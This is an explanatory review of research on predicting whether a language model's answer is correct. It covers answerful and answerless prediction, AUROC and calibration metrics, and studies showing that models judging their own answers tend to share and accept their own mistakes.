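# Separating world knowledge from self-knowledge when language models predict whether an answer is correct

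## What it means to predict whether an answer is correct

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one short piece, or token, at a time. Its answers to questions about law, medicine, history and code come in much the same fluent prose whether they are right or wrong. In correctness prediction, a system estimates the probability that a model's answer to a given question is correct, without looking anything up. Success at this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because a system can predict correctness well for several reasons, most of which have nothing to do with a model's knowledge of itself.

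### The task and its two forms

Suppose the model being tested, called the target model, is asked "Who was the third president of the United States?" and answers "James Monroe". A grader that has the reference answer, Thomas Jefferson, marks this wrong. The grader can be a few lines of code that compare strings, or a second language model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil et al., 2026) uses a language model as the grader because its target models wrote whole paragraphs rather than single names. The predictor has to output a probability that the answer is correct without seeing the reference answer. It may be the target model itself, another language model or a small statistical classifier.

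The grader's mark belongs to one response, and a model can answer the same question differently on different tries, because it usually picks its tokens partly at random. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, print five sample answers to the third-president question: Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson again and Washington. A target that behaved like this would be right two times in five. So "Is 'James Monroe' correct?" deserves a probability of 0, while "Will this model get the question right?" deserves about 0.4. These are different quantities, and the notation keeps them apart (the vertical bar means "given"):

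P(correct | question, response)

P(correct | question)

In the answerful setting (the first line), the predictor receives the question and the target's response. In the answerless setting (the second line), it receives only the question. Xiao and colleagues prompt a language model with a yes/no question in both settings. For the answerful setting, they ask whether the response correctly answers the question. For the answerless setting, they name the target model and ask whether it will respond correctly. They also tried an intermediate version for multiple-choice questions, in which the predictor receives the letter the target chose but none of the text around it.

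### What a predictor can draw on

Suppose a predictor gives "James Monroe" a probability of 0.03. It could have arrived there in several ways.

The simplest kind of knowledge the predictor can use is world knowledge. It has learned from its training text that Jefferson was the third president, so it rejects the answer "Monroe". It needs no information about the target to do this, and would reject the same answer if a person gave it.

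Question-side information is what any reader can tell from the question, such as that it concerns American history, asks for a name, or covers a common topic. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, call these features "public" because any model that processes the question has access to them. Since the question here is easy, a predictor with only this information would probably predict, wrongly, that the target answers correctly.

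A track record is a log of the target's past answers, each with the grader's mark. Xiao and colleagues contrast language models with human forecasters, who write down their predictions and correct for habitual errors. Language models generally keep no such log, so researchers have to supply one. If the log shows that this target often mixes up the early presidents, the predictor can lower its estimate before it considers Monroe.

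The wording of a response can also help predict whether the answer is correct. "I believe the answer is 4" and "4" give the same answer, but if the target hedges more when it is wrong, anyone who reads the full response can use the hedging as evidence of an error.

Self-knowledge, the last and hardest to isolate, is information about a model's own state that helps to predict its correctness and that an outside model lacks. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this state might include whether the model succeeded in retrieving a fact from memory, or how confident its reasoning was. For example, a target might answer "James Monroe" while it has an internal signal of failed recall that no outside model can access.

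A predictor that can't see the answer can't use its wording, and it can't use most of its world knowledge because it has no claim to check. It can still use information in the question and the model's track record. Hiding the answer therefore makes the test a better measure of self-knowledge but does not fully isolate it.

### Self-knowledge as a comparison with an outsider

The definition above includes an outside model, an idea that comes from philosophy, where "privileged access" is the special relation people have to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, but other people have to go by what you do and say.

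*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives a testable definition of introspection. Under this definition, a model reaches a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger second model, given the first model's training data and the same query, does not. One counterexample in the paper is that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6. A model may report this correctly, but so would many others, so the correct report is not evidence of introspection. The same is true of much answerful prediction. The target may well reject "James Monroe" when it sees its own answer again, but so will any model that knows the list of presidents.

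Accurate prediction does not show self-knowledge, even when the predicted fact is about the predictor. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. In their experiment, four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is, was high or low. Whatever the true setting, the models nearly always reported "high" after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after being asked for a factual one. Other models that judged the same sentences did no worse than the model that had written them.

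Song and colleagues also require the process to be more reliable than any that a third party could run with equal or less computation. This requirement matters for language models in a way it does not for people. A researcher with access to a model's internals can in principle read any state in it, so without the requirement nothing inside the model would count as private.

The result of any such comparison depends on how strong the outsider is. If the outsider is weak, the target wins simply because it is the better predictor. A strong outsider may win through world knowledge and hide a real advantage that the target has. Experiments therefore need to estimate the self-advantage, which is how much better self-prediction (predicting one's own correctness) does than cross-prediction (predicting another model's) after controlling for differences in predictor strength. Even a clear self-advantage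 would leave some doubt because, as Binder and colleagues concede, a particular second model's failure to predict a fact is informative but does not prove that the fact could not have been derived from the data.

Earlier work used "self-knowledge" more loosely. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured it by whether a model expresses uncertainty about questions that have no definite answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe. GPT-4 scored 75.47%, while two human volunteers averaged 84.93% by judging the questions, not the model. Recognising an unanswerable question is a useful skill, but it relies on information about the question.

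### Where the probability comes from

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced two measures that much later work builds on. In one of them, P(True), the model answers a question, then receives the question again with its answer as a "proposed answer" and two options, (A) True and (B) False. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so the experimenters can use the probability of "(A)" as the model's confidence. Xiao and colleagues do the same with the token "yes".

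The largest model in the 2022 study had 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). When it gave an answer a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. The method worked less well when the prompt had no example questions, and P(True) then tended to be near 0.5 whatever the answer. It worked better when the prompt also listed several of the model's other attempts at the question, at least for short answers.

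This self-evaluation involves less self-knowledge than the name suggests. Kadavath and colleagues say that P(True) addresses "a question about the world", and they note that their models had no way to distinguish tokens they had written from tokens that someone else had supplied. Newer chat models can use the conversation format, which marks who wrote what. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, such models are significantly more confident in an answer that appears as their own output than in the same answer from a user. This is a bias towards their own output, since the same answer is equally likely to be true whoever is marked as its author.

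P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the model's estimate of how likely it is to answer a question correctly, made from the question alone. The model has to learn to make this estimate from a record of its own successes and failures. Kadavath and colleagues call this "really a question about the model", but add in a footnote that the model might only be learning how hard questions are in general. This is the main worry about predicting correctness without seeing an answer. Their 2022 work therefore already covered prediction both with and without an answer to judge.

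A researcher can also fine-tune a model as the predictor, which means training it further on examples of the task. Each example contains a question, with or without the target's response, followed by the grader's verdict of "yes" or "no". Xiao and colleagues used close to 10,000 such examples per target and dataset, then read the probability of "yes" as before.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes while processing text. Training a probe doesn't change the model. Ashuach and colleagues train a linear classifier on a model's activations at the last token of each question to predict whether the target model will answer correctly. The activations can come from the target or from another model given the same question, so probes make it easy to compare predictions based on the target's own activations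 with predictions based on another model's.

Models can also state their confidence in words ("I am 80% sure"). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against treating this stated confidence as interchangeable with token probabilities, because one can be well calibrated while the other is not.

### Scoring a predictor

Suppose the target answers ten questions and gets eight right. The third-president question is one of its two failures. Three predictors assign confidences to the ten answers:

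- The flat predictor gives every answer 0.8.
- The sorting predictor gives 0.9 to five answers, all of them right, and 0.6 to the other five, of which three are right and two wrong.
- The underconfident predictor splits the answers into the same two groups but gives them 0.4 and 0.1.

| Predictor | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.16 |
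| Sorting | 80% | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Underconfident | 20% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.425 |

Accuracy is the share of answers on which the predictor's verdict matches the grader's, with a confidence above 0.5 counted as a verdict of "correct". The flat and sorting predictors both call all ten answers correct, so both score 80%, although the flat one has no information about any particular answer. Binder and colleagues use this kind of guessing as their baseline. If a model outputs even numbers 80% of the time, always predicting "even" is 80% accurate, and they count a predictor that does no better as a failure. In tests by Xiao and colleagues on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam spanning many subjects, Llama3-70B judged its own answers by P(True) with 79.8% accuracy. The model gets about 78% of MMLU right, so always saying "yes" would have been almost as accurate.

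AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. Eight right and two wrong answers make 16 pairs. For the sorting predictor, the five right answers at 0.9 each beat both wrong ones, which gives 10 wins. The three right answers at 0.6 each tie with both wrong ones, which adds 3 more, for an AUROC of 13/16, or 0.81. The flat predictor ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as a coin flip. Llama3-70B has an AUROC of only 0.584, despite its score of 79.8%.

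Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The scorer groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The sorting predictor's 0.9 group was right every time, a gap of 0.1, and its 0.6 group was right three times in five, a gap of zero. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.05. The flat predictor has an ECE of 0, the best possible score, but an AUROC of 0.5. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this combination as a degenerate case.

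The underconfident predictor's confidences are far too low, but it orders answers as well as the sorting predictor does. The two therefore have the same AUROC, which depends only on order. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It penalizes both poorly calibrated confidences and poor ordering, and it ranks the sorting predictor first.

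AUROC is more informative about self-knowledge than calibration error, the other main measure. A predictor can reach a low calibration error just by learning how often the target is right, and poor calibration is often easy to fix. Kadavath and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that a single rescaling of their probabilities largely corrected this on three evaluations. Calibration errors from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers may group predictions differently. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten groups, while *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation* divides the confidence scale into ten intervals of equal width.

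### Trusting an answer and choosing a model

Someone deciding whether to believe an answer such as "James Monroe" can use any predictor that works. A prediction based on world knowledge is a second opinion, only as reliable as the second model's knowledge of the subject. That is good enough for questions about presidents, but much less useful when a question is so hard that no available model has the answer, which is probably where a warning would be most valuable. A target model with self-knowledge could still flag its own weak answers there. Song and colleagues care about the stricter definition because introspection in their sense would let people bypass external evaluators, whereas a self-report that any outsider could match is no different in practice from using one.

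A router sends each query to one of several models, such as a small cheap one or a large expensive one, and ideally decides before any of them has spent computation on an answer. With no response to check, it must estimate P(correct | question), so a high score in the answerful setting is weak evidence of how well a router will do. Each model's track record may be enough to make good estimates, whether or not the models have any self-knowledge.

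What a prediction is based on also determines which model should judge the answer. If target models were much better than other models at predicting their own correctness, each would be the natural judge of its own answers. Xiao and colleagues found little sign of this advantage. Without it, a developer does better to choose the model that knows the most about the subject, or the one with the best record of the target's past mistakes, whether or not it wrote the answer.

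## How seeing the answer confounds the test

A predictor that sees the target's answer can work out its own answer, compare the two, and predict "correct" if they match. This method can score very well using only world knowledge.

### A predictor that only compares answers

Suppose a target gets 70% of a set of four-choice questions right. An unrelated predictor answers 90% of them correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the target's. When the predictor is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options.

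If the target is right, the predictor's verdict is right whenever it has the right answer too, which is 90% of the time. If the target is wrong, the verdict fails only when the predictor is also wrong (one time in ten) and has picked the same wrong option (one time in three). Its accuracy is therefore

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1/3) = 0.63 + 0.29 = 0.92

The predictor is right about 92% of the target's answers, and it has no information about the target at all.

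The target can judge its own answers by the same method. If it checks each answer against the belief that produced it, the two always match, so it says "correct" every time and scores 70%. Neither predictor used any self-knowledge, so the target's lower score doesn't show that it is unusually bad at knowing itself. The outsider scored higher because it checked the answers against its own beliefs, which sometimes differed from the target's.

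The table below shows how this gap changes with the outsider's level of knowledge. Every outsider's mistakes are independent of the target's. The third column is the share of the target's wrong answers that the predictor labels as correct.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider that knows 90% of the answers | 92% | 3% | 0.93 |
| Outsider that knows 70% | 76% | 10% | 0.80 |
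| Outsider that knows 50% | 60% | 17% | 0.67 |
| Target that rechecks its own belief | 70% | 100% | 0.50 |

An outsider that knows no more than the target still beats it by six points, because the two get different questions wrong. An outsider that knows only half the answers is less accurate than the target, at 60% against 70%. The target then seems to have a self-advantage, but that advantage comes from saying "correct" every time. AUROC would reveal the problem in this case. The problem is harder to spot with a real target, whose confidence varies from answer to answer.

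Xiao and colleagues encountered this confound when they compared two large models with the answers visible. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at judging both models' answers, which they attributed to Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers.

A predictor can also judge an answer by checking it directly, without comparing it to an answer of its own. For example, it can check a completed Sudoku grid for repeated digits even if it couldn't have solved the puzzle. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped most on logic puzzles and school mathematics. It helped less on questions of fact and specialist knowledge, where, they argue, checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. A predictor that compares answers is therefore a reasonable model for exam questions like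 those in MMLU. On Sudoku, the predictor can find the error by inspecting the grid, but that doesn't tell it anything about the target either.

### Judging an answer as a reading task

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue more generally against showing the predictor an answer. They use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a factual question, and they distinguish detecting one after the model has answered from predicting one before it answers.

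Their predictor is a probe, written φ, that reads the target's internal state after the target has processed a question. They divide the information in that state into question-side information, s_Q, and information specific to the model, s_M, such as whether it possesses the fact it needs. If k̂ is the probe's guess about whether the answer will be right, then self-awareness in their sense is

k̂ = φ(s_M)

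A classifier that judges a finished answer has more to work with. It also receives the question itself, x, and the model's answer, ŷ:

k̂ = φ(s_M, s_Q, x, ŷ)

Only the first of these four inputs involves self-awareness. Seo and colleagues worry that seeing the answer makes the task "more of a reading comprehension task" over the question and answer, which a classifier could do without using the target's internal state. They conclude that prediction before the answer is the cleaner test, although s_Q is still present, and they devote much of their work to estimating its contribution.

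This argument rests on the structure of the task. Seo and colleagues call it intuitive and don't back it with an experiment that compares the two settings. It seems right, since removing x and ŷ can only reduce the number of ways to succeed without self-awareness. But some information about a model's own state might arise only while the model answers, for example when it begins a calculation and gets stuck, and a test that stops before the first token would miss this information.

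Seo and colleagues partly allow for this. They compare prediction before the answer to the quick feeling of knowing that people have before they can produce a name, which they trace to brain activity within 300 to 500 milliseconds of a question. They compare checks after the answer to slower, deliberate review, and they think a robust system may need both. Their argument covers only questions that require recalling a fact. A model that misreads a passage it has been given makes a mistake of comprehension, which better awareness of its own memory wouldn't prevent.

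### When the judge shares the mistake

The outsiders in the table made their mistakes independently of the target, but real models' mistakes are correlated. Kim and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time (cited in Song 2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*).

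The outsider that knows 90% of the answers could make all its mistakes on questions that the target also gets wrong, and always pick the same wrong option. Its accuracy in judging the target's answers would then fall only from 92% to 90%, but the share of the target's wrong answers that it accepts would rise from 3% to 33%. Accuracy is a poor guide to shared mistakes, and the studies that look for them mostly report how often a judge accepts an answer known to be wrong. A model that judges itself is the extreme case, because it may make all the same mistakes when judging as it did when answering.

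*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of this. It had six fairly small vision-language models answer questions about medical images from five datasets, such as which organ a scan shows or whether a finding is present. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they were more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

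That doesn't yet show that models share their own mistakes, because a lenient judge accepts any model's mistakes. So Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from six models and had each model judge all of them, for a total of 122,364 judgments in which any acceptance was an error. All the judges received the same prompt, and none was told which model had written an answer.

They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression in which some terms are fixed quantities to estimate and others are random variation between items. In outline:

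log-odds of acceptance = judge + author + dataset + self + random terms

The judge term accounts for each judge's general leniency. If a model labels nearly every answer correct, this term is high for all the answers it judges, including its own. The author term accounts for how plausible each model's mistakes are, since some models may write wrong answers that every judge accepts. The random terms allow for differences between questions and between inputs, and for a judge being more lenient on some questions than on others. The self term applies only when the judge and author are the same model. It is estimated separately for each judge and captures any extra acceptance the other terms don't account for.

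All six models had a positive self term, with odds ratios from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. Suppose a judge would accept another model's wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5. It would accept its own wrong answer to the same question 78% of the time with an odds ratio of 2.32, and 93% of the time with an odds ratio of 8.53.

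Jin and colleagues say that their result doesn't identify what causes the effect, but they mention shared blind spots and answer style as possibilities. The comparing predictor could explain the effect simply, without requiring a model to recognise its own writing. A judge that misidentifies the lung in a scan as the left one will accept "left lung" from any author, and it is also the author most likely to give that answer.

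A model's own mistakes are always on questions it got wrong, while other models' mistakes include many on questions it got right, which it can easily reject. The random term for each pairing of judge and question should remove some of this difference, but probably not all of it, because each question has only a handful of wrong answers. This matters little for a test of self-knowledge, since either way the judge accepts an answer because it has nothing better to compare it with.

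A further experiment supports this account. Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. The new answer was the same as the old error or compatible with it in 79.0% of cases, and it was right in only about 8%. They also tested a judge that re-solves the question and compares the two answers. It accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, whereas the models had accepted 68% to 76% when they judged the answer directly. The re-solving judge behaves much like the target in the table that rechecks its own belief and accepts everything.

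#### Is it only a liking for one's own answers?

A model might favour whatever it wrote, right or wrong, in which case the odds ratios would be weak evidence about mistakes in particular. Jin and colleagues checked this with a smaller set of 1,200 answers, half of them right. They measured how much more often each judge accepted its own answers than other models' answers, separately for right and wrong ones. On average, the preference was 7.09 percentage points larger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2.21 to 11.97).

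The difference varied widely between models. It was about 26 points for Gemma-4-E4B and 14 for Lingshu-7B, but roughly zero for two of the six models and −7 for another. MedGemma, which had by far the largest odds ratio, preferred its own answers by 13 points when they were wrong and 14 when they were right. When Jin and colleagues tested each model separately on the odds scale and corrected for the six tests, no model's difference was statistically significant. So there is decent evidence that the models accept their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes, but weaker evidence that this goes beyond a general preference for their own answers.

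The two explanations are also harder to separate than this suggests. A judge that only checked whether an answer matched its own would favour its own right answers as well, because they always match, while another model's right answer matches only if the judge also got the question right.

These effects may not be the same size for text. Jin and colleagues compared five models and found that the same kind of self-check accepted 22 to 34 percentage points more wrong answers on medical images than on general images. They treat medical images as a revealing case, not a typical one.

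### Similar models make lenient judges

If shared beliefs are the problem, a judge should also be more lenient towards other models that resemble it. Lu and colleagues looked for this in text by having models judge solutions from themselves, from other models in the same family (such as two sizes of Llama3) and from models in other families. The judges could reason in writing before giving a verdict.

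Their main measure is verifier gain, which is the judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) minus the target's original accuracy. If a system keeps drawing answers from the target until the judge accepts one, the long-run accuracy of the accepted answers equals that precision. In the worked example, the outsider that knows 90% of the answers accepts 63% of all answers rightly and 1% wrongly, so its precision is 98% and its gain is 28 points. The target that accepts all its own answers has a precision of 70% and a gain of zero.

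Gains were smallest when models verified their own answers and largest when the judge came from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also better judges overall, but they accepted more wrong answers from themselves or their own family and slightly fewer from other families. In the two model families that Lu and colleagues could compare before and after additional reasoning training, the training made models better judges of other families' answers but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

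To measure resemblance directly, they turned the solutions of twelve models into vectors representing their meaning and calculated how close the vectors were for each pair of models. The judge accepted more wrong answers when the vectors were closer, both within model families and across them. The gain across families fell as similarity rose.

This correlation has at least one other possible explanation. Two accurate models will produce similar solutions because both are usually right. The few mistakes an accurate model makes are probably on harder questions, where any judge would have trouble. Unlike Jin and colleagues, Lu and colleagues don't model the author's contribution separately from the judge's, so some of the apparent bias towards similar reasoning might arise because strong models' mistakes are hard to catch.

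In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level mathematics problems from three leading models of that year: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong. The three models then judged the same steps, so each judged its own work and that of the other two.

Gemini and GPT-5, the two strong judges, were both worst at catching wrong steps in Gemini's solutions, and GPT-5 did better on its own. Gemini's mistakes seem to have been hard for both models to spot, so its poor result on its own solutions may not show that it is blind to its own mistakes in particular. All three models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, found Claude's mistakes the easiest to catch, although Claude called most steps correct no matter who wrote them.

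Gemini showed some sign of favouring its own work on correct steps, accepting 92.9% of its own and 85.1% of GPT-5's. This could be a preference for its own style, or Gemini could follow an argument more easily when it would have made the same one. Three models are too few to say much more, but the results show why a comparison of self- and cross-judgment has to allow for how hard each model's mistakes are to catch.

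### Does a second model find different mistakes?

Song (not the Song who ran the temperature experiment) asked a practical version of the question, which was whether both reviews should come from the same model when there is time for only two. Claude Opus 4.6 apparently wrote all the test material, 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with five errors planted in each. The same model reviewed the work in a fresh session, as did GPT-5.4 and two versions of Gemini 2.5.

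One same-model review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two same-model reviews found 64 (42.7%). This would be expected if a model tends to miss the same errors twice. However, two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces of work where both could be compared, they found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference too small to rule out chance. So the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer, and Song says the design can't separate the two explanations.

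The result is only loosely relevant to shared mistakes. According to the study's logs, the author model planted the errors on instruction, in separate sessions. A model that deliberately replaces a right figure with a wrong one presumably had the right figure to begin with, unlike a model that writes a wrong figure because it believes it. A same-model reviewer in this study could therefore catch mistakes that it would never have made unintentionally.

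The data also have problems. Song excluded one same-model run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and the remaining same-model records can't be checked against raw output. The three same-model runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the run that found 56. The program that matched findings to errors used Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in that run were in English, so the program may have missed some of the errors they found. The study offers suggestive evidence about how to combine reviewers, but it adds little to what Jin and colleagues found about models and their own mistakes.

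### When a model's check on itself does help

A model can still learn something by looking at its answer again. In the *Hard2Verify* data, a model that called all of its own steps correct would judge as many steps correctly as it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues found that all three models did better than that on most problems, so they were catching some of their own mistakes. The marking scheme may have helped them a little, because it also counted every step that depended on an earlier mistake as wrong, and a model that noticed the first mistake could reject the steps that followed from it.

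Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, reports a much larger benefit for one model. The study compares P(True) with confidence measures already available from the answering step. Five small models answered multiple-choice questions, and each model's answer was the option to which it gave the highest average log-probability per token. These averages also gave a first measure of confidence. Each model then judged whether its chosen option was true.

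On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the first measure, which averages log-probabilities, was barely better than chance for Qwen2.5-7B, with an AUROC of 0.555. P(True) raised this to 0.886, and it raised the AUROC of two other models by about 0.21. Part of Qwen's gain was due to the weak baseline, since summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them gave an AUROC of 0.753 without a second pass. P(True) was still 0.133 higher than that.

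A P(True) score of 0.886 is hard to explain if the target always agrees with itself, but the way the answers were chosen may account for it. Averaging over tokens is a rough way to choose a model's answer, and Qwen was right only 60% of the time under this rule. When Phalod used the summed scores for both the answer and the confidence, the error rate among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence was 23.5%, compared with 27.1% with P(True), even though the AUROC was lower. That suggests the summed scores picked better answers. If so, the model often had the right answer available when the averaging rule chose a wrong one, and the true-or-false question let it use that knowledge, much like the outsider giving a second opinion. No other model judged the same answers, so there is no way to tell whether Qwen had any advantage over an outsider with the same knowledge of science.

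The benefit largely disappeared on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved, from 0.593 with the averaged scores to 0.667 with P(True), but the summed log-probabilities did better than both, at 0.742. For a distilled DeepSeek model, P(True) scored 0.494, down from 0.614 with the averaged scores. For TinyLlama it fell to 0.363, well below guessing, so the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Phalod suggests that a model may be able to detect shaky reasoning but not a fluent false answer. He calls this an interpretation, since the two sets of questions differ in many ways. The result is consistent with shared mistakes, because a model that has learned a misconception will probably choose it as an answer and then judge it correct.

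How the model checks an answer also matters. Jin and colleagues had the model answer the question again, work out which feature of the image would decide between its two answers, and then look for that feature without being shown either answer. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 39.5%, from 58.9% with the best existing alternative, using the same model throughout. The models evidently had some information they weren't using when they simply judged an answer. But that information was about the image, and nothing suggests that another model given the same narrow task couldn't have found it too.

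### How an even result can hide self-knowledge

In the worked example, two targets are each right on 70% of the questions, and their mistakes are independent. Each judges the other by comparing answers and scores 76%. Each might also have a private signal, perhaps a sense that it failed to recall something, that flags one in five of its own wrong answers and never flags a right one. When it judges itself, it says "correct" unless the signal appears, so its accuracy is also 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76.

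Self-prediction and cross-prediction are exactly equal. An experimenter would probably report that the models have no self-knowledge, even though both have some by construction. If the outside model had the correct answer to 90% of the questions, the signal would have to flag nearly three quarters of the target's mistakes for self-prediction to match cross-prediction.

Correcting for differences in strength doesn't solve this, because the two targets are equally strong. A regression like the one Jin and colleagues used doesn't solve it either, because its self term combines every effect specific to a model judging its own answers. Shared mistakes make the model more likely to accept its own wrong answers, and self-knowledge would make it less likely to, but the term only shows the net effect. An odds ratio of 8.53 means that the effects favouring acceptance are much stronger than any opposing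 ones, but there could still be a weaker effect in the opposite direction.

A target may also have acted on its self-knowledge before the test begins, by catching its mistakes while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", a crude measure of self-checking. These phrases appeared in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from judging their own finished answers, while Llama3 and Qwen2.5 gained something. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that models which already check themselves while solving a problem leave little for a second check to find. If so, the mistakes left in a finished answer are mostly ones the model didn't doubt when it made them, and a model that often doubts itself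 and acts on it could score worse at judging its own answers than a model that never checks.

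## How predicting without the answer works, and what it leaves in

A predictor can't compare answers if it never receives the target's answer. In the answerless setting, it has to forecast success from the question.

### From graded answers to a trained predictor

Xiao and colleagues build an answerless predictor in five steps:

1. They put a dataset's questions to the target model and save its responses. On MMLU the targets wrote 198 tokens on average, and some answers to mathematics questions ran past 1,000.
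2. A second language model grades each response.
3. They delete the responses, which leaves pairs of a question and a label.
4. They fine-tune a language model on 70% of these pairs, close to 10,000.
5. They test it on another 25%, about 3,500 questions it hasn't seen.

The answerless prompt begins "You are predicting the likelihood that [model name] will respond correctly to a prompt", then gives the question and asks for "yes" or "no". It names the target in the third person even when a model is predicting itself. Because the wording doesn't identify the target as the predictor, the training has to bring out any self-knowledge the model has.

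The fine-tuning adjusts a small set of added weights in a single pass over the data and scores the model only on the "yes" or "no". When Xiao and colleagues trained an answerful predictor on 16 examples at a time, its calibration error was 0.025. When they trained it on one example at a time, the error rose to 0.146, although accuracy was slightly higher. A low calibration error can therefore depend as much on the training setup as on the predictor's knowledge.

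Hiding the response makes the task much harder. When the target was Llama3.1-8B, a predictor trained on its record had an AUROC of 0.857 with the full response and 0.735 without it. Some of the remaining error is probably unavoidable, because each label comes from only one response, and the target might have done better or worse on another try.

### Two versions from 2022

Before these experiments, in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate P(IK), their own chance of answering a question correctly. They considered having the model state its confidence in words, in steps of 10%, but found no major gain from this in early experiments. Instead, they added a "value head", an extra output that gives a single score, and fine-tuned the whole model along with it.

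Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the head learned to output about 0.67. Using many samples avoids most of the luck in grading a single response. But it still measures success, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. They credit Owain Evans with an example, "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]", which a model could get right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

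The table gives results for their largest model. The first pair of columns is for training on trivia alone, and the second is for training on the first four tasks together. Neither training set included GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
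| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (fill in a missing word) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On trivia, the scores were very well calibrated. On new tasks they were often far off, and mostly too low. The model trained on trivia was very good at separating the arithmetic problems it got right from those it got wrong, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, much like those of the underconfident predictor in the earlier example. On LAMBADA it gave low scores to nearly everything. Training on four tasks made the model overconfident on GSM8K, where it had been underconfident.

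A model with a general sense of what it knows should carry that sense from one task to another, so the weak transfer to LAMBADA counts somewhat against P(IK) as a measure of self-knowledge. The strong transfer to arithmetic isn't much evidence for it, because any reader can tell which problems are harder. The problems included "36 plus 32" and "7,781 minus 5,071", and a language model of that period was more likely to get the second one wrong.

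Also in 2022, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, in *Training on the Test Set*, proposed the "assessor", a separate model trained on another system's test results. Their complaint was that an overall benchmark score doesn't tell anyone how a system will do on a particular new problem. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write the assessor's estimate as

R̂(r | π, μ)

This is the estimated probability of result r, given a system with profile π and a problem μ. They wanted every deployed AI system to come with its own assessor.

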